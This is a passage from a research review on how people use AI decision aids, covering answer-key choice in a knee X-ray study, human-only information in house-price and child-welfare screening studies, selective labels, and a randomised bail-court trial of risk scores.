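They also asked 18 moderators, nearly all from Discord, to compose juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original pool, and their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Part of that difference may come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. Still, if the figure is roughly right, the correct answer for about one comment in seven could depend on whose judgement counts.

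The study did not test reliance, but it suggests how a reliance score could mislead. A moderator who overrules a toxicity flag may be applying her community's standard correctly, and an experiment that scores decisions against the majority vote would count this as an error. There may be no single true label, so the experimenter has to choose whose judgement to score against and report that choice.

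### The same decisions scored twice

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) directly test how much the answer key matters. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, students gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction, confidence and a heatmap, and then gave a final diagnosis. The X-rays and labels came from a public repository that grades knees from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The sample had no borderline (grade 1) knees. The researchers trained the AI on labels from the same repository and chose the 50 images so that it was right on 35.

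A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the original labels, the AI's predictions or each other's grades, and settled their disagreements in a meeting. This panel placed 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1. It also judged that five knees labeled healthy in the repository were diseased.

The table shows how much the AI appeared to help under each way of scoring. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds of a right answer were higher with the AI.

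| Scored against | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository labels, without the knees the panel called borderline | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel, without borderline knees | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, borderline counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, borderline counted as diseased | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% by the repository's labels, a gain most papers would report as a clear benefit. The effect is not significant in the main analysis under any of the panel's three versions of the labels. But on the 27 clearer images, both sets of labels give almost the same estimate, so the effect loses significance there mostly because images were left out. The benefit was concentrated on the 23 borderline knees, where seeing the AI's answer moved 116 decisions towards the repository's label and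 26 away from it. It is doubtful that these changes made the students better at diagnosis, because the panel could not place those knees in either class.

Rescoring the same decisions also changed the reliance results. Students followed about 52% of the AI's wrong advice by the repository's labels and about 35% by the panel's labels on the clearer images. Relabelling five images had a large effect. On three of them, 101 decisions that agreed with the AI changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance, and on the other two, 51 changed the opposite way. The kind of mistake also depended on how borderline knees were scored. Most over-reliance meant accepting a false alarm when they counted as healthy, and all of it meant accepting a missed disease when they counted as diseased.

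The panel's grades aren't necessarily more accurate than the repository's. The three readers agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they sometimes gave different final grades to images with identical initial ratings. The confidence intervals for the first and third rows of the table also overlap heavily, so the study is weak evidence that the AI's true benefit is smaller than it first appeared. It is stronger evidence that the choice of answer key can change whether a small study's result is statistically significant. The model also didn't seem to reproduce the repository's particular errors. It matched the original label on 61% of the images the panel disputed and on 82% of the others, which is the opposite of the clustering in the loan officer example. But the researchers fixed the AI's mix of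 errors when they chose the images, so the study can't show how often such clustering occurs in practice.

### Tasks with firm answers

Experimenters can reply that many laboratory tasks don't have this problem. As in the jellybean study, participants who compare geometric shapes or estimate the nutritional content of meals are trying to find the recorded answer itself, and researchers can check it without relying on anyone's opinion.

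Some tasks lack a firm answer even though their outcome is already fixed. A moderator's decision doesn't change how toxic a comment is, but people still disagree about how to label it. In the biography task, a person listed as a professor may also be a physician.

Whether an answer is firm also depends on the question. A house's sale price is a firm answer to what it sold for, but only a proxy for what it is worth. If a bank made a loan, its records can show whether the borrower fell three months behind, but not whether the bank was right to lend.

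An experiment on a firm-answer task can therefore provide good evidence about how people weigh advice when the standard is clear, but much less about loan officers, doctors or moderators, who may reject advice because they doubt the standard. For such tasks, researchers could follow Baltay and colleagues and score the same decisions against more than one defensible answer key. They could then report which findings hold under every key, how they built each key, how much the experts agreed and how they handled ambiguous cases.

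## Information that only the human or only the AI has

A loan officer may also reject the AI's advice because she has information the model lacks, which researchers call human-only information or model unobservables. Guerdan and colleagues describe a physician who looks at test results as they arrive, while the model has only the patient's medical records. Some of this information would be easy to record, but some, such as how frightened a caller sounds, would be hard to enter in a database.

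A model may also use data that the person never sees, because the organisation forbids access or because there is too much to read. Suppose a bank's model draws on years of card transactions that its officers cannot open. If it flags an application that looks sound, the officer cannot tell whether the flag reflects something in the transactions or is a mistake. A few researchers now build this difference in information into their experiments. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a house-price study with two models. One uses two features that the researchers expected to add to what participants knew, and the other uses four features that people can easily interpret.

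Most experiments show participants exactly the data the model uses, so neither the human nor the AI has information the other lacks. Liu and Steyvers point out in *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry* that existing research tends to give people and AI the same task.

### Why identical inputs matter

Organisations keep people in decisions for several reasons, including accountability, but a main one is that a person may have relevant information that the model lacks. When an experiment shows participants just the model's inputs, they can outperform it only by interpreting the same facts better. Such an experiment therefore tests human oversight without one of its main advantages.

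In the invented loan study, suppose the bank also interviews all 100 applicants. In 10 of the interviews the officer learns a fact that she considers decisive and that contradicts the AI's advice. The AI is wrong in 8 of those 10 cases. If she always follows the AI, she makes 80 correct decisions. If she decides those 10 cases by the interview and follows the AI in the rest, she corrects 8 errors and introduces 2:

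80 + 8 − 2 = 86

(If the interviews had pointed the right way in all 10 cases, the total would be 88.)

Suppose researchers give participants the same 100 files without the interviews. Nothing in the files marks the 10 cases as unusual, so participants have no good way to find the 8 errors. Participants who use their own judgement score 78 and the AI scores 80, so the researchers might reasonably conclude that people should always follow the AI. A bank that adopted this advice would lose six correct decisions in every 100.

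The AI's overall accuracy would not help the officer either. The AI is right on 78 of the 90 other applications (87%) but on only 2 of these 10, and only the interview reveals which 10 they are. Psychologists call such situations "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will make his regular trip to the cinema because its inputs don't include the fact that he has just broken his leg.

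### Two experiments on house prices

Two of the reviewed experiments gave people advice and varied the information that only the human had, and both used house prices. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) recruited 120 people online and analysed data from 101, after removing outliers and anyone who entered a price above the known maximum. Each participant estimated the prices of 15 houses in Southern California. The AI had learned from each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these facts, and 48 of them also saw a photograph of the house. Every participant first gave their own estimate, then saw the AI's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then adjusted it.

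| Average error | No photograph | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participants with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Participants who had both the photograph and the AI made errors about 9% smaller than the AI alone, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Without the photograph, the advantage was 2% and not significant. Participants who had the photograph but not the AI did not outperform the AI, so the gain came from combining the two. This is fairly direct evidence that human-only information can produce complementarity.

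The conditions were favourable, though. The researchers stressed to participants that the AI had not seen the photograph, and every house came with one, whereas a loan officer has to think of the right question to ask. The statistical tests also appear to compare people on a fixed set of houses, so they support the claim that other participants would gain on these 15 houses but provide little evidence about different houses.

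Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether it helps to remind people what information the model lacks. They had 664 American adults price 12 houses with immediate feedback and then 12 more without it. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's estimate of its price. The researchers had withheld three of these facts from the model (the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating), which cut its accuracy from 80.63% to 69.77%. One group received no prompt, a second received a single message at the start that named the three missing facts, and a third received the same message and also saw the missing facts highlighted beside every house.

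On average, participants' estimates were $17,841 closer to the sale price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 without prompts, $15,560 with one prompt and $20,226 with repeated prompts, but neither prompted group was significantly more accurate overall than the group without prompts. Participants seem to have discovered the useful facts themselves, as 80% mentioned at least one of the three when describing how they made their predictions.

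The prompts did change how people used the model. Without repeated prompts, participants with a lot of experience browsing homes relied less on the model, and one explained that its predictions did not help "since they were missing information". With repeated prompts, they were more likely to start from the model's estimate and adjust it for the missing facts. The single prompt slightly increased errors among the 492 less experienced participants. That effect only just reached significance and may not be real, but Holstein and colleagues suspect that the prompt made people distrust the model without helping them correct its estimates.

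The study had no group working without the model, so it cannot show that people with the model did better than people alone. Learning was also easy, because participants had only eight facts to scan and saw the true price after each practice house. Workers at a child maltreatment hotline have hundreds of data items. Prompts might help more there, but this experiment cannot show whether they would. The facts the model lacked were also listed in a table, while much of the information that only humans have consists of impressions nobody has written down.

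### What call workers did with the Allegheny score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child maltreatment hotline. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. They hear the caller and can look up the county's records. The tool uses only the records, which include earlier welfare contact and criminal justice involvement. It predicts whether authorities will remove a child from the home and whether someone will call about the child again, and scores the risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

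A technical fault let researchers study what workers did when the score was wrong. Some database queries returned zeros instead of real entries, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, usually by a small amount. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recomputed the scores from corrected data and analysed 27,575 records on children from 11,802 calls.

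The tool clearly influenced workers. The overall share of calls they screened in for investigation stayed around 45%, but they screened in more of the high-scoring calls and fewer of the low-scoring ones. However, they did not follow the tool blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of all calls labeled as needing a supervisor's approval to reject, but 57% of those labeled this way by mistake. When scores were too high, the researchers saw a clear correction only in the top group.

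A recomputed score is only a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was good. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked whether the agency opened a case after investigating. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those the tool had underrated and for 15% of the others. This is good evidence that workers were finding families whom the agency considered in need of help. But the measure depends on a colleague's judgement and exists only for investigated families, so it cannot reveal mistakes among the calls that workers screened out.

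The study is weaker evidence about information that strictly only the human has. Workers could see the correct entries in the county's records, so they may have caught many errors using data the tool was supposed to have, without relying on the caller. They had also learned to read those records before the tool was introduced, and newer staff might do worse. The study had no random assignment, but deliberately showing call workers wrong scores would be hard to justify ethically.

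In interviews summarised by Holstein and colleagues, many call workers were unsure which information the model had and wanted the software to explain how that information complemented their own. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports from the same body of research that workers received little explanation of the tool, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative "game" of working out how it behaved. Workers in Allegheny had to guess what information the tool lacked, whereas the researchers in Hemmer's experiment told participants.

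### Whether overrides made decisions fairer

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' actual decisions with what the tool would have done alone. It repeats their earlier analysis with corrected data from the county. The comparison covers calls on which workers had discretion, and its figures imply that a fully automated tool would have investigated every child it rated high risk.

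| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The difference between workers and the tool was similar in the original analysis (a disparity of 9 points for workers and 20 for the tool), so it does not depend on the errors in the first dataset. Part of the difference may arise because the hypothetical tool investigates more families overall, and a stricter cut-off could change its disparity. The disparity also barely changed once workers had the tool. The study therefore supports the claim that workers kept the tool from widening the disparity, but not that workers and the tool together narrowed it much. A smaller disparity does not show that the individual decisions were right.

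The accuracy results were less stable. Measured against the outcomes the tool predicts, the tool was more accurate than workers in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) and less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also found that workers were not trying to predict those outcomes, so this is partly another case in which the standard for a correct answer is questionable.

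In a different child-protection setting, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. Across the whole sample, access to the score cut screen-ins of Black children by 13 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise and Black children were a small share of the sample. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. Whether human discretion makes decisions fairer therefore seems to depend on the workers and on the tool.

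### The objection that people misuse extra information

Critics of human overrides have good evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on American bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention grew. Like call workers, the judges had, or thought they had, information that the score lacked.

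People can also double count information that predicts the outcome well on its own but adds little because the model already captures it through other facts. In Holstein's study, the type of heating predicted price well, but giving it to the model would have raised accuracy by only 0.80 points. Participants did not double count it, perhaps because they could see that heating made little difference, since 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type. A loan officer who learns that an applicant has a prestigious job might well double count it if the model already uses income.

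In the loan example, this can quickly erase the benefit. Suppose the officer who scores 86 also overrides the AI in 15 of the other 90 cases because of a vague impression from the interview. If her impressions are no better than chance, she will on average correct 2 errors and reverse 13 correct decisions. Her score would fall to 75, which is worse than always following the AI. With two possible decisions, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

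But this is a reason to measure overrides, which an experiment cannot do when the human and the AI have identical inputs. Identical inputs remove both the decisive fact and the misleading impression, so the experiment can measure neither the gain of 6 nor the loss of 11. Experimenters could instead give participants human-only information of varying quality, including some that is useless, and test whether they can tell the difference. Hemmer's experiment tested only a useful kind.

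### When independent information helps in theory

Recent theory suggests that the value of AI advice depends on whether the person and the AI make different errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person who has her own estimate and sees an AI's estimate, but does not know how good the AI is. If she knew, she could benefit from any advice that was not entirely redundant. Without that knowledge, she needs a rule that helps at every level of AI quality she considers possible.

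In the version with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists if the AI's estimate has at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth, and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. The rule is to find the part of the AI's estimate that hers does not predict, and adjust her estimate by a small, cautious multiple of it. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is still possible, but only when

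shared error < (AI's minimum link to the truth) × (share of her estimate's variation that is noise)

Shared error here means the largest covariance that the human decision-maker considers possible between her errors and the AI's. The AI's link to the truth is the covariance between its estimates and the truth. If that link is at least 0.5 and 40% of the variation in her estimates is noise, she can tolerate shared error only below 0.2. The better she is on her own, the less shared error she can tolerate.

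This is a reason to expect laboratory results to understate the value of combining people with AI. Participants who read the same file as the model will probably tend to misjudge the same applications, while an officer who has interviewed the applicant has additional information, so the officer's errors need not match the model's. Still, a person and a model can err differently on the same file, and their errors can be correlated even when they have different information. When Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of large language models, the errors were positively correlated, and prompting the models to consider factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation without consistently removing it. Their guarantee also compares the person using AI only with the same person working alone, so it does not ensure that the pair will beat the AI.

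To pass that harder test, the person has to know when to overrule the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) bases its conditions for complementarity on whether the person or the AI can identify and correct the other's errors. It builds on earlier proofs that a fixed rule using only the overall accuracy of each generally cannot achieve complementarity. If the officer knows only that she scores 70 alone and the AI scores 80, she has no reason to overrule it. She reaches 86 only because she learns from the interview which cases are different.

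Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical case studies and found that complementarity could survive some over-reliance if clinicians and the AI made sufficiently different errors. But they describe a "dominance trap", in which a much more accurate AI leads people to correct it less often. A bank that buys a better model could lose some of the benefit of its interviews, even if its officers learn as much from applicants as before.

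## Decisions that change the outcome or hide it

When a loan officer overrules the AI because of something she learned in an interview, the bank can check her judgement only if she approves the loan, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even then, the terms she sets may affect whether the applicant can repay. In many laboratory tasks, the outcome is known whatever the participant decides, and the decision doesn't affect it.

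Estimating the calories in a meal or counting the objects in a picture is decision-independent, because no guess can change the right answer. Treating a patient, setting bail and making a loan are decision-dependent, because the decision can affect the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues point out that organisations often introduce AI tools hoping to change the outcome that the model predicts, whereas laboratory studies often use tasks in which no decision can change the outcome.

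Experiments that replay past loans or court cases fall somewhere in between. Participants cannot affect a loan that has already ended, but the officers who handled it did, and their decisions shaped the records now used to score participants. An experimenter who scores decisions by repayment has to leave out everyone those officers refused, because refused applicants have no repayment record. Experimenters can instead treat the old decision as the correct answer. Cau and Spano's loan experiment used "accept" and "reject" as the recorded outcomes, so every request had one, but a participant could score well by agreeing with the earlier lender, whether or not that avoided any defaults.

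### What a bank's records leave out

Suppose a bank received 1,000 applications and approved 600, and 60 of those borrowers (10%) defaulted. If the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 30%, approving everyone would have led to 60 + 120 = 180 defaults, or 18%. The bank cannot learn this from its records because they show repayment only for the applicants it approved, which is known as the selective-labels problem. The records are consistent with any overall default rate from 6% (if none of the 400 would have defaulted) to 46% (if all of them would have).

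The missing outcomes would do little harm if the officers had refused 400 applicants at random, since the approved and refused groups would then be alike. Selection bias makes the groups differ. Suppose the officers approved every higher-income applicant and a third of the lower-income ones:

| Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused | Defaults if approved (unknown to the bank) |
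|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 400 | 20 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Lower income | 200 | 40 (20%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Total | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |

Lower-income people make up a third of the borrowers but 60% of the applicants, so the 10% default rate among borrowers is too low an estimate for all applicants. The bank can partly correct it, because it did lend to some lower-income applicants. If it assumes that the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted at the same 20% rate as the lower-income borrowers, it expects 80 more defaults and an overall rate of 14%.

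The remaining gap, from 14% to 18%, comes from confounding. Perhaps the officers interviewed the lower-income applicants and refused those who seemed about to lose their jobs, a risk not recorded in their files. Such interviews can help an officer outperform the AI, but they make it harder to evaluate the AI (or the officer) from the bank's records. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, decision-independent tasks do not have this drawback. In the house-price experiments, for example, participants' private information could not distort the record of sale prices.

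In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) propose a way to estimate how well a model will perform in a new population when past decisions have hidden some of the outcomes. They give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the unrecorded ones, and adjust for differences between the old and new populations. In tests that included hospital records, their estimates tracked the model's true error better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. But they must assume that the file contains everything relevant that influenced which outcomes people recorded, which they note the data cannot test directly. In the loan example, this kind of correction would raise the bank's estimate only from 10% to 14%. To learn the true figure, the bank would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

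### When the decision changes the outcome

Guerdan and colleagues describe two kinds of decision that affect the outcome being predicted, opportunities such as loans and interventions such as tutoring. A bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan if given one, while a school wants to know how a student would do without extra help, so that it can help those who would otherwise fail.

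Suppose 40 of 100 struggling students would fail without tutoring, but the school tutors them all and only 10 fail. A model trained on these records would estimate a 10% risk for similar students. If the school trusted that estimate, it might withdraw tutoring from the students who benefit most. Coston and colleagues showed in 2020 that models trained this way systematically underestimate risk for high-risk people who respond well to help.

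A deployed prediction can also cause such effects. Suppose a bank flags 100 borrowers, 30 of whom would default on ordinary terms. If the bank responds by offering them easier payments and only 10 default, the prediction has helped prevent defaults, and the model will appear to have flagged 90 reliable people by mistake. If the bank instead charges them more interest and 45 default, the prediction has helped cause defaults, and the model will look more accurate than it was. Either way, a new model trained on these records would learn the effects of the bank's policy along with the borrowers' circumstances.

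Researchers call predictions performative when they change the data later used to train models. Ulichney and Coston connect performativity to selective labels, but their method evaluates a fixed model and assumes that people with the same recorded facts have the same outcomes in the old and new populations. A model that changes outcomes once people act on it could break that assumption. To study this in a laboratory, experimenters would need outcomes that respond to participants' decisions. For example, they could simulate borrowers whose chance of default depends on the interest rate participants set.

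Intervention effects and selective labels are easy to confuse in bail cases. Suppose a judge sets bail that a defendant cannot pay, and he commits no crime while in jail. Unlike the applicant whom a bank refused, he has a recorded outcome of no new crime. An analyst might conclude that no label is missing and train a model on this outcome. But the defendant may have stayed out of trouble only because he was in jail. By ignoring this intervention effect, she could wrongly teach the model that defendants like him are safe to release. If she deletes the record instead, she avoids this mistake but has a selective-labels problem, because the remaining records cover only defendants whom judges released. In both cases, she doesn't know what he would have done if released.

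### The one experiment on selection bias

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the only experiment the review classifies as a study of selection bias. The researchers recruited over 4,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 occupations and ranked the four candidates they would most recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned male or female names and pronouns to the profiles, so the same surgeon was Robert Brown for some participants and Mary Brown for others. Women made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the candidates in the main lists.

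If gender had no influence, the number of women chosen should follow the pattern of random draws. With four women on the list, about 1.4 participants in 100 would choose all four by chance, but 16 in 100 did for obstetrician-gynaecologists. Participants shown balanced lists chose women 60% of the time for this occupation and 58% for nannies. These preferences persisted when the researchers changed the share of women on the list, and they came mainly from female participants.

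Peng and colleagues also report significant bias for urologists and dermatologists, but the evidence is weaker. The urologist result depends almost entirely on six people who chose no women, when chance predicts one or two such people. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 14 occupations.

With balanced lists, they found no significant bias in the other ten occupations, including orthopaedic surgery, where only 5.3% of practitioners are women. They conclude that showing recruiters a balanced list can correct for a skewed pool of candidates in many occupations, but not where people have strong preferences about gender. But a hundred participants per list could easily be too few to detect a small bias, and choosing a nanny for a friend differs from hiring one.

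The experiment shows that a candidate's gender can influence who gets chosen, which is only the first half of selection bias. In a deployed hiring system, those choices would then determine whose job performance the employer records and what the next model learns. Nobody in the experiment got a job, and participants saw no predictions from a real AI system, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people use advice from a model trained on biased selections.

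### A randomised trial in a bail court

A field trial can measure the effect of AI advice even when the decision hides some of the outcomes. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe one in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores with real judges. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release the arrested person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then combines the scores with other considerations to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

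A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without it. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or ties to the area. The randomisation ran for 30 months from mid-2017. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases from the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up for each.

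The judge issued 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without a printout and 705 in the 948 cases with one. The printouts could still have helped if the judge released the same number of people but chose them better. To find out, the researchers need to count mistaken signature bonds, given to people who then commit a crime or miss court, and unneeded cash bail, imposed on people who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe whether cash bail was unneeded in any individual case. The court recorded new crimes by 110 of the 481 people who received cash bail, but these records don't show what those people would have done on a signature bond.

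*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the change in total errors anyway. The table applies the paper's method, without its statistical adjustments, to the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes.

| Judge's decision and what followed | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
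| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

1. The first row gives the mistaken signature bonds, which fell by 1.07 percentage points.
2. Everyone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond either got one or got an unneeded cash bail. The share of unneeded cash bail is therefore the total share of such people minus the second row.
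3. Nobody knows that total, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group from the other. The second row rose by 0.67 points, which means that unneeded cash bail fell by 0.67 points.
4. Together, the two kinds of error fell by 1.74 points.

The researchers can estimate this change without knowing whether the judge alone made errors in 22% of cases or 48%, both of which fit the data. A bank could use the same method by showing the AI's flags to officers for a random half of applications, and it would not need to approve anyone it would normally refuse.

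The 1.74-point fall could easily be chance, because the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial might still have missed a benefit of a few points. The judge did pay some attention to the printouts, and agreed with the recommendation 5.6 points more often when it was visible. A small effect would fit the wider evidence. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal justice and finds that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

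### Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone

The algorithm never set bail on its own, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended for each defendant. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements matter for the comparison. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. The researchers can see what these defendants went on to do, and so whether the judge or the algorithm was right. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would not have. No one knows what those defendants would have done on a signature bond.

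Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range, from the algorithm being right in all the unknown cases to it being wrong in all of them. With 89 such cases, the range is about 19 points wide. Data from the other half of the trial narrow it to 15 points or less, because the judge there disagreed with the algorithm in this way less often, leaving fewer unknown outcomes.

Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone would have imposed more unneeded cash bail than the judge alone for all three outcomes, and the comparison with the judge using the printout was similar. The evidence on total errors is less clear. The paper's results section reports significantly more errors by the algorithm only for violent crime, while its introduction also includes missed court dates. The results section seems to be right, since the paper's analysis of how to weigh the two types of error clearly favours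 the judge on missed court dates only if one unneeded cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as one mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The researchers could not show that the algorithm alone was better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model, by giving it the facts the algorithm uses and asking it to act as the judge. Llama 3 would also have imposed more unneeded cash bail than the judge. A major advantage of the method is that the model never had to decide a real case. The result provides little evidence about newer models, and the judge may have done better partly because of the police officer's account, which neither the algorithm nor Llama 3 had.

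Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a rule about when to show judges the recommendation. The best rule they found showed it only for defendants with fairly high scores on the other two risks and a flag for violence, and it reduced errors on new crimes by only about one percentage point.

### What the trial cannot identify

The method defines a correct decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would have committed a crime either way, even though it did not prevent the crime. Imai and colleagues try to separate three types of people. Preventable cases would offend only if released, risky cases would offend regardless, and safe cases would not offend either way. A helpful score should make the judge stricter with preventable cases and more lenient with safe ones.

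This requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. One is that stricter bail never makes anyone more likely to offend, which could be false if someone turns to crime after struggling to raise the money. Estimating the size of the effects also requires assuming that the data include everything relevant the judge knew. That is doubtful because lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family. The researchers therefore tested how much their results would change if this assumption were wrong. They found that the scores had little overall effect and no substantial effect on racial differences. There was suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men at high risk.

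Both papers assume that the printout affected defendants only through the decision between a signature bond and cash bail. But the judge could also order monitoring or drug testing. If the printout influenced those orders, it could have changed defendants' behaviour, and the analysis would attribute that change to bail. The outcome data also remain provisional. Imai and colleagues report that 29.4% of defendants missed a court date, while Ben-Michael and colleagues report 18% for the same number of cases.

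Random assignment also does not guarantee that the judge decides cases without a printout as a judge who had never used the algorithm would. The same judge saw the scores in about half of the cases and might have applied what she learned from them to the rest. Imai and colleagues tested for such an effect and found none, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one, as *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes.

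## Goals, payoffs and incentives that experiments leave out

In the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues could record new crimes and missed court dates, but a judge setting bail also has to consider the defendant's liberty and the hardship that jail causes a family. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "omitted payoffs bias" for factors that matter to the decision-maker but that a model trained on the available labels only partly reflects. Some researchers apply the term only to flaws in the prediction, such as measurement error. This report uses "omitted payoffs" more broadly, for goals or harms that matter to the decision-maker but are missing from the AI's prediction and the study's score.

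An experiment on lending can involve three sets of payoffs. The bank has goals, such as making a profit and treating applicants fairly. The researchers state payoffs in their instructions, or imply them by scoring participants on accuracy. The participants earn money, which may be a fixed amount or depend on their decisions.

The stated payoffs can leave out goals even when the participants are experts. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) studied how judges respond to explanations of a pretrial risk score. The researchers told participants to balance the risk to society against the defendant's freedom, but not to consider jail capacity or local law enforcement practices. They also did not say how much risk should outweigh how much freedom.

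### When the accurate decision loses money

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1, a default costs it 9, and a refusal earns nothing. If p is the chance of default, approving the loan earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

If a bank gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 9 when the borrower defaults, approving a loan has a positive expected payoff only when the chance of default is below 10%. For an applicant with a 20% chance of default, the bank expects to lose 1 by approving. A participant scored on accuracy should still approve, because approval has an 80% chance of matching the recorded outcome.

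In the invented loan study, 10 of the 50 applicants whom the AI did not flag defaulted, which is also 20%. A participant who always follows the AI approves all 50 and makes 80 right decisions out of 100. The bank earns 40 from the repaid loans and loses 90 on the defaults, for a net loss of 50. A participant who refuses everyone makes only 50 right decisions, but the bank loses nothing. This participant would also have a 50% under-reliance rate by the usual measure, for rejecting 40 of the AI's 80 correct recommendations.

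Other goals can raise the highest chance of default a lender should accept. Suppose a public lender values every loan to a low-income household at an extra 2, whether or not the household repays. A repaid loan is then worth 3 and a default costs 7, so the lender should approve any low-income applicant whose chance of default is below 30%. Approving the applicant with a 20% chance of default now gains 1 on average.

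If the cost of defaults is the only thing missing, a developer can fix this by having the AI flag everyone whose default risk is above 10%. This is much harder in a bail court, where people disagree about how many days in jail are justified to prevent one missed hearing.

### Do risk scores change how people weigh risk?

Supporters of risk scores in government often assume that a score improves an official's estimate of the risk without changing how much that risk counts in the decision, but earlier experiments could not test this. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw a risk score. The score may have raised their estimate of the risk, or it may have made them care more about risk.

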